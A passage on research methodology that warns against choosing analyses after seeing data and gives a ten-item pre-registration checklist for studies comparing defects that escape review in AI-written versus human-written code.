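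### What to fix in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can reach almost any conclusion. Rahman and colleagues compared agents' code with people's in 88 ways. Depending on the analysis, Devin's code lasted longer than people's, lasted about as long, or needed changing sooner. Devin's code also appeared to need more changes soon after merging, but this result depended on a time window they had chosen after looking at the data. It didn't reappear in any of five tests on data they had held back.

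They propose a ten-item checklist for studies of merged code. The list below is our adaptation of it for the hidden-defect gap. A team should write down its answers before the first period begins.

1. Which code counts, how the team decides whether a person or an AI wrote it, and how it counts lines.
2. What counts as a defect, how to rate its severity, and when counting starts.
3. Which checks are in the frozen set and the updated set, with versions, a date and a price limit.
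4. The reference effort and the target escape share.
5. The follow-up window, and what happens to code that is too young for it.
6. How much people and machines will search for defects after release, and how the team will estimate the defects that nobody finds.
7. The main baseline, and how the team will handle changes in the mix of defects.
8. The smallest change that would matter, the number of defects needed to detect it, and how to allow for defects that tend to escape together.
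9. The results to publish whatever they show: the escape share at the reference effort, the hours needed for the target, the defect rate, escapes per thousand lines and total escapes, all with raw counts, plus an individual account of each severe escape.
10. At least one alternative analysis, such as a different window or severity rule, to publish beside the main one.
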